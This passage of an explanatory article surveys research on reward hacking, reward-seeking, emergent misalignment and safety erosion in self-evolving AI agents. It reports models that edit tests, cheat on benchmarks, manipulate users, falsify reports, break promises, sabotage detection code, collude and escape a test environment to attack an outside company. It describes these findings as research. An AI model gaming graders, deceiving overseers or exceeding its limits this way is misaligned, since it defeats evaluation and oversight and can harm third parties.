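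A single share $p$ can also hide differences between tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies already present in the pretraining data. Suppose that before training, an agent uses a strategy in half of its attempts at every task, and that after training, it uses the strategy in all attempts at half the tasks and in none at the rest. The strategy's overall share is still 50%, although its share has changed on every task. In the paper's experiments, getting better at a strategy sometimes mattered less than selecting the right one.

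Two models can also score the same before reinforcement learning and then learn at different speeds. Reflection shortened the reasoning in its conversational fine-tuning examples and made it less formulaic. The starting scores did not change, but the model trained on the revised examples improved much faster under the same reinforcement-learning recipe. The starting scores evidently did not measure something about the model that affected what it could learn.

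The range of training tasks also affects which strategies spread. Training reinforces a trick suited to one game only in that game, but it can reinforce a general habit of reasoning in every task where the habit helps. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about the reward itself dominant, even if such reasoning is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

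## Reward hacking and reward-seeking

An unplanned strategy can also exploit a weakness in the grader. Suppose the booking agent finds the hidden test suite and edits it so that every test passes. It earns a reward of 1, but the program still rejects every reservation for 29 February. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well with the grader without doing the intended task.

Researchers distinguish reward hacking from two related problems. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, leads to misconduct in unrelated situations.

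### Telling the three apart

The standard example of reward hacking without reward-seeking is a boat in a racing game, as Meinke (2026), a researcher at Apollo Research, notes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The program steering the boat had no concept of a grader, but it learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Meinke also describes reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a coding agent could hardcode the answers to the tests but does the task properly because it expects a grader to notice the hardcoding.

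Emergent misalignment can also occur without reward hacking or reward-seeking. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to imitate insecure code. Those models had no reward to exploit, yet some gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Case | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for points | Yes | No | No |
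| An agent solves a task because it expects a grader to catch cheating | No | Yes | No |
| A model trained on insecure code gives harmful advice | No | No | Yes |

Reward hacking and reward-seeking therefore need separate evidence. A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats but doesn't show why. A strongly reward-seeking model can still have a low rate, because it will behave well when it expects to be caught. Meinke worries about how such a model behaves when it expects a weak grader or none.

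### More tools, more ways to cheat

In single-answer training, a model can cheat only through the text of its answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that had to work out a logical rule from examples. The grader checked only whether the answer labelled each example correctly, and the trained models listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

An agent with a shell can read the grader's files, change the tests or search the web for a solution. With many turns, it can look for weaknesses, try to exploit one and learn from the result. If it has a 2% chance of finding a usable weakness in each turn, it will find at least one in about 64% of 50-turn episodes.

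In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to beat Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The models had no realistic way to win without cheating, so these rates may not apply to tasks that an agent can solve.

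Models also often cheat on tasks that are possible. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. A model passes an exercise by submitting a hidden string called a flag. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's own files. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task using information that the realistic version of the task would not provide.

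Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat and, in the strictest version, warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but each model made only 23 attempts per prompt, so one or two extra cases could account for such an increase.

The UK government's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a test or takes a prohibited action. The institute uses another language model to read the full trajectory and detect cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. All five frontier models in its cyber tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked the models about their behaviour afterwards,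 the models called it wrong less than half the time.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents saw a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

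The effect carried over to new tasks. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The shared record changed the agents' behaviour without any further training.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

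The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
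| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a score of 4.1% could come from occasional cheating in every scenario or consistent cheating in one.

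The test also uses a broader definition than "scoring well without doing the task". In one run, an agent freed up space in a shared store, as the task required, but crossed a boundary by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Because the definition is broader, the rates are not directly comparable with those from the chess or hacking experiments.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

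In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model descriptions of ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in a prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and in tests unrelated to those tasks it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

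Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but its misconduct continued in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the misconduct. The researchers had told the model about the hacks and chosen environments where hacks worked, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

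Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the design at UK AISI with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found emergent misalignment, but unevenly. Telling the model about the hacks in a prompt produced the worst individual examples, while some runs with synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo.

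Golechha and colleagues also compared runs with and without a training penalty. Without the penalty, the model reasoned about the hack and was misaligned more often. They suggest that a similar effect in production training could contribute to reasoning that does not reflect the real basis of a model's decisions.

Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026 with a study of reward-seeking models. Faisal reports that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

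Training a model to cheat in some ways can also make it cheat only in other ways, a weaker effect than emergent misalignment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models much more often used exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to. Such a model has learned to exploit graders in general, but it may behave normally when there is nothing to exploit.

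### Simulated users as graders

When the grader is a person, manipulation can be a form of reward hacking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from users simulated by language models. The agents helped users make bookings in one setting and held therapy-like conversations in another. They learned to deceive and manipulate users when this earned better feedback, for example by saying that a failed booking had succeeded.

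Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the agents learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately. An average over all users would hide most of this manipulation. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers built the vulnerable users into the simulation, so the result shows that training can find such users, but not how many real people would respond the same way. Later work gives another reason for caution about artificial feedback. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined a different study, which had found that training on human feedback makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The post roughly reproduced a simulated version of the result in the original set-up,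 but the result did not hold in the one setting it studied with a more realistic set-up.

More recently, Rosu and Wang's auditors showed the same dependence on the grader, becoming manipulative or careful according to their reward.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tells these models apart by creating a conflict between the two.

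Its simplest version uses the stylistically neutral choice between building a Python list with a one-line *comprehension* and building it with a longer *for-loop*. The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, with about 10 million tokens in total.
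3. One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents. A second copy trains on two sets with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewards for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Both copies receive the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

The model is following the grader if the first copy uses comprehensions much more often than the second, and following users if the first copy uses them less often. The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

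Anthropic had already trained a Llama model on documents describing a grader's preferences, in that case 52 biases of reward models. The new element is the pair of opposed beliefs. When Højmark and colleagues taught a model about only one party's preferences, it often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. A model that learned that the grader liked comprehensions might therefore have used them to please users. OpenAI's account of the study adds that the documents might make a model more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them. Neither explanation predicts a large difference between the two copies of the model, because both read equally about comprehensions and for-loops.

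The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 recognised the prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

### From rates to a score

Let $p_1$ be the share of solutions with a given feature from the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ the share from the copy trained to believe the opposite. The study's score is the difference between the two log-odds:

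$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive score means that the model follows the grader's preference. If one copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the other in 30%, the score is the difference in log-odds, 0.85 − (−0.85) = 1.7. Using log-odds keeps features that are already very common or rare from distorting the average. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts for 0.41, because the first rise halves the share of solutions without the feature.

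A score of zero is ambiguous. The model may care equally about both parties, or it may have failed to recall the documents.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please graders, swapping the grader's and user's preferences changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

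On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model did. The researchers also found that this version had learned its role least well. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at measuring its absolute preference.

### o3 during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

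They tested three style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint for every combination of pairing and style choice, making 36 models per checkpoint. Each model then worked on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average score rose from the early checkpoint to the late one in all three pairings that included the grader, and stayed flat or changed less in the other three. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and a task about keeping promises, while results were mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

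The rise might occur only because later checkpoints absorb documents better. The flat pairings are some evidence against this but don't rule it out, because better absorption would strengthen an existing preference for the grader without creating one between users and the law. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately explained the rise.

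A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

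| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

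The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the 87% rate afterwards does not mean that they made the model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. Even if the grader always rewarded honesty, though, the model would stay honest only as long as it believed this.

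Some of the model's reasoning stated the choice explicitly. In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure and predicted that the grader would only run the tests. The checkpoint then broke the promise. The researchers selected this transcript as an example, so the rates are better evidence.

On the study's tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their choices depended on it to very different degrees. Counting how often they mentioned the grader would have missed most of the change between them.

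### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat. It rewarded them for passing unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had not built these models, so they were a fairer test of the method than the team's own versions of gpt-oss-120b.

The table shows how many percentage points the rate of comprehensions moved towards the grader's preference on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties.

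| Model | Original | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Training to cheat increased reward-seeking in both models, but by very different amounts. The documents never mentioned the exploit, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the increase. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward during training. Kimi K2.5's scores could be too low because documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may be less relevant to a model made by Moonshot, a Chinese company.

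These results connect reward hacking and reward-seeking, but the two are distinct. When cheating earns the reward, training can teach a model a specific trick, a general interest in the grader, or both. Training evidently taught gpt-oss-120b both.

### Does more reinforcement learning produce more reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. Their argument has four premises:

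1. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns more reward more common.
2. Working out what the grader rewards, and then doing it, earns a high reward in almost any environment.
3. Capable models know enough about their training to do this.
4. Further training does not easily remove the habit, because a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that shares its developers' aims.

The basic claim about reinforcement, which is the selection rule from the earlier discussion of unplanned strategies, is the least controversial part. There is also good evidence of grader awareness in models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the output of early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 included speculation about what a grader would check. Monitoring the same model's internal activity revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although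 neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

When a grader rewards exactly what its developers intend, reward-seeking has no advantage, because a model that just does the task scores as well as one that thinks about the grader. The extra reasoning may even hurt performance. This weakens the claim that tracking the grader helps in almost any environment. If both models score equally, training neither removes reward-seeking nor favours it.

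Reward-seeking therefore gains mainly when the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, or when the instructions are unclear and guessing what the grader rewards helps. Suppose a grader has a flaw in 10% of tasks, and a reward-seeker earns 1 on those tasks while other models average 0.4. Its advantage over all tasks is then 0.06. By the selection rule, that is enough for reward-seeking to spread, though five times more slowly than with an advantage of 0.3. On this account, the spread of reward-seeking depends on the quality of the graders as well as the amount of training.

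The o3 results fit the argument but come from a single run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues also measured mostly short programming tasks. They did not compare single-answer training with multi-turn training, so the study doesn't show whether longer episodes strengthen the effect. Longer episodes might do so, because they give agents more opportunities to find a flaw in a grader.

People disagree about how much it would matter if reward-seeking grew. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction when researchers first looked at o3's reasoning was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less concerning. A model that cares only about its score in the current episode has little reason to deceive its developers over a longer period.

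Meinke's counterexample is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Meinke argues that training had surely not rewarded attacks on Hugging Face, so the agents attacked it because they were pursuing a high score. A general habit of getting around obstacles could also lead to such an attack, but the messages about the scorer make Meinke's explanation more likely. Under either explanation, the damage spread outside the test even though the goal was limited to one episode.

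Reward-seeking also weakens the evidence from safety tests. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded will pass, but its score will not show how it would behave unobserved. If developers then train against a bad behaviour, the model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting.

### The null result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking.

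The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Apollo Research and OpenAI | vigji |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3, a frontier model in 2025 | Olmo 3, an open research model |
| Comparison | Four checkpoints within one run | Checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning |
| How the model learned the documents | Full fine-tuning | Small added sets of parameters, called adapters |

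Adapters alone are unlikely to explain the result, because Højmark and colleagues also used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large effects. The amount and kind of reinforcement learning may matter more. Unofficial notes titled *OlmoRL / GRPO* put Olmo 3's training set at roughly 100,000 prompts in four domains. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for o3, but o3's run was probably much larger. Olmo's graders may also have had fewer exploitable flaws, in which case reward-seeking would have earned little extra reward.

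*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often Olmo 3 says that it may be in an evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose with fine-tuning on examples, fell sharply when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three additional weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter model. This result is compatible with vigji's, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader. It suggests that awareness can grow before reward-seeking appears, and that a longer run might still produce reward-seeking.

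The method could also explain the null result. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that it would be unclear whether a null result on a new model meant little reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Even in their own experiments, models sometimes recalled the documents when asked directly but not while working on a task. The Olmo 3 result would count most strongly against the general argument if the same documents clearly changed the behaviour of an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader.

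## Misevolution

Shao and colleagues use *misevolution* to mean self-evolution that makes an agent less safe without anyone intending it. Unlike reward hacking, it doesn't depend on a flaw in the grader, and it can happen while the agent improves at honest work. Suppose the booking agent keeps notes on its repairs, and after a few weeks they include advice to run commands immediately because asking for confirmation wastes turns. Following this advice does make repairs faster. But when someone later asks the agent to clear out old reservations, it deletes current ones without checking.

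Misevolution needs no attacker, unlike an outside attack, in which someone plants the harmful content, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The distinction is less clear when an agent stores something an attacker gave it. Misevolution also differs from reward hacking during training, which changes a model's weights because cheating earned a reward. It can happen without changing the weights and can result from legitimate successes.

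Ordinary loss of skill makes an agent worse at its job but not necessarily more dangerous. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. After five rounds of easy problems, with the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, the share of hard problems on which the model used the tool fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The experiment did not measure whether the model had become less safe.

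### Four routes

Shao and colleagues tested changes to all four components of an agent. For three of the components, they used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious code, and counted how often the agent clearly refused.

| What changed | System and model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | Mathematics problems: 54.0% to 72.6% |
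| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | Software bugs: 46.0% to 60.0% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | Programming exercises: 81.6% to 93.3% |

A developer who measured only ordinary performance would have accepted all three changes.

**Model.** After training on its own puzzles with Absolute Zero, the 7-billion-parameter coding model refused one malicious request, down from 50. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Checks every ten training steps showed a gradual decline. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from tasks of increasing difficulty, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5%. It had become much better at ordinary computer tasks, so some of the increase may reflect greater competence. But it also stopped refusing some harmful instructions,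 and its rate of unsafe completions on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

**Memory.** SE-Agent worked through 50 software bugs three times and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in the prompt, the same model refused far fewer malicious requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The new prompt also encouraged the model to use the strategies to complete its task, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the memories from the effect of that encouragement.

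A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was treating refunds as a way to earn ratings. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves so that a harmful shortcut appeared successful. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses in 39 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response. The test shows how easily misleading memories can sway a model, but it doesn't measure how often such memories arise.

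**Tools.** Agents first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then received a similar job in which a careless tool would be dangerous. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. The experiment has no baseline for comparison. An agent that wrote new code for the second job might have made the same mistakes, so the result shows that agents write insecure tools, but not that reusing them increases the risk.

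**Workflow.** AFlow searched through 20 rounds of candidate workflows and settled on one that makes three attempts at each task and selects an answer. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, and the selector picks working code whenever it has any, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

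$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because real attempts at the same request are not independent.

Shao and colleagues also compared memory and workflow changes in the same 72-billion-parameter model and judged the workflow changes more damaging. That ranking holds for successful attacks, which rose by 28.7 points with the new workflow and 21.9 with memory, but not for refusals, which fell by 30.7 points with the new workflow and 34.4 with memory.

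### Three proposed causes

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and easily overwritten, that agents trust unchecked information (including their own records), and that repeated feedback strengthens an agent's focus on goals until the agent neglects safety. Their experiments test some of these explanations more thoroughly than others.

The best evidence concerns shallow safety training. Absolute Zero generated ordinary coding puzzles with no harmful content, yet training on them weakened the model's safety. Shao and colleagues then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Its share of safe responses fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They attribute the damage to optimisation pressure. The comparison suggests that training on harmless data is enough to erode safety, but it gives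 no reason to blame reinforcement learning in particular, since imitation did more damage.

The evidence for misplaced trust in memories is indirect. Telling SE-Agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself restored some refusals. Misplaced trust would explain this, but the instruction may also have worked as a general reminder to be careful.

Shao and colleagues did not directly test the growing focus on goals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. On a test of web agents, GPT-4o's rate of harmful compliance rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. The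 content of the memories therefore mattered, not just the length of the prompt. GPT-4o became even less safe when more memories were retrieved at once.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to *execution bias*, meaning that the memories describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to decline them. They read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fit this explanation. In a household simulation, however, they traced 38.9% of Claude's cases to memories that corrected the format of its output. In those cases, Claude had apparently been willing to act even without the memory but had failed because of formatting errors.

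Experience can also make an agent safer. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that behaved safely in 44.1% of one benchmark's tasks at the start of a session and in 72.5% after 20 earlier interactions. A copy fine-tuned for safety fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. These results are evidence against a general rule that agents become less safe with experience. The effect may depend on how safe the agent is to begin with, and on whether it sees whole interactions or only instructions for how to succeed.

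### Refusals after search training

A narrower question is whether learning to use tools through multi-turn RL, on tasks that people supply, weakens refusals the model learned earlier. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. They then gave the models harmful requests and scored the safety of their refusals, answers and search queries.

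In ordinary use, Qwen's refusal score was about the same before training (91.8%) and after (92.5%). When asked how to launder money, the trained model declined and searched for the legal consequences instead. But when the user told it to begin with the words "I need to search for more information", it made several harmful searches in a row, each about a different step of the crime.

Yang and colleagues reported that search safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The prompt also made the original models less safe, but the trained models' safety fell further. Even without the prompt, the trained Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search.

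This probably happened because the model was rewarded for correct answers, which favours queries that closely repeat the user's question. Nothing in the reward reinforced refusing or rewording the question. GRPO did more damage than PPO on average, perhaps because it credits every token equally. The researchers ran each configuration only once. They also tested only search, so the result may not extend to agents that write code or operate a computer.

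Tools can weaken refusals even without new training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that process images with and without tools. Tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), models followed 33.6% of their harmful tool calls with a written refusal in the same turn. A test that checks only the final answer would count some of these cases as safe.

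### Copying what others got away with

Agents can also drift by imitating behaviour that succeeded for others. Han and colleagues placed eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter model in a game where each chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. The capital of agents that didn't collude stayed the same.

The untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time at first. Training with GRPO lowered this to 35.7%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 57.1%. Collusion rose again over three rounds in which agents could see everyone's earlier choices. But when success required six or eight colluders, early failures reduced it, often to almost zero.

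The payoffs explain much of this pattern. Let $P$ be the probability that at least three of the other seven agents collude. Colluding pays on average if

$$1.2P + 0.8(1-P) > 1,$$

which means that $P$ must exceed one half. If the others decide independently, this happens once each colludes with a probability above about 36%. The agents trained with GRPO started almost exactly at that point, so a lucky first round could tip them over it. When six colluders are needed, the threshold is about 64%. Han and colleagues describe the result as alignment eroding, but the agents were also responding sensibly to evidence that collusion paid.

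Vaid studied whether agents imitate cheating when the instructions explicitly forbid it. Each programming problem had a visible test with a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions prohibited writing special code for the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

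Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so seeing an accepted cheat did cause much of the cheating.

Vaid's experiments suggest that the record both acts as permission to cheat and shows agents a method that works. Among agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this. Permission therefore has an effect even when agents have no method to copy. But the example also seems to matter, because 68% of agents still copied the cheat when a line in the record said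 that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised it, down from 96%.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation, but not well outside it. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without that history. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in a shared memory or a training set would have a more lasting effect.

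### Weak models and removable memories

Many of these experiments used models that were not very safe to begin with. Two of the four Absolute Zero models were base models, and the 72-billion-parameter model in the workflow experiment initially refused only about a third of malicious requests. A decline in these models' safety is weak evidence about a carefully trained commercial system. Claude Opus 5.5's results support this objection. It reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

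But a model that starts out safe can still become less safe. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of malicious requests before it had memories and just over half afterwards. Of the seven models Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest on the web test, but it also became less safe. Stronger safety training probably reduces misevolution, but most of the evidence comes from models that are now at least a year old. No experiment covered here follows a current frontier agent through months of real use.

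An advantage of stored memories over weights is that people can read and delete them. In Shao and colleagues' hand-written cases, the unsafe responses disappeared without the memories. But deleting a memory does not reverse a refund the agent has already issued or recover a file it has leaked, and someone first has to notice the problem. Reading the entries may not reveal it, because in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiments each entry was harmless on its own and the danger came from their combined emphasis on completing tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can rewrite its components between inspections, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed an audit.

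### Checks on memories and tools

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each of three routes. The table compares the original agent, the evolved agent, and the evolved agent with the remedy. Higher figures mean a safer agent.

| Remedy | Measure | Original | Evolved | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning after self-training | Safe responses, Absolute Zero 7B base | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
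| Instruction to treat memories as reference only | Refusals, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Safety instruction in the selection step | Refusals, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The memory instruction recovers little, but it is worth using because it did not reduce the number of software bugs the agent fixed. Storing examples of refusals helps more directly, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that it also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

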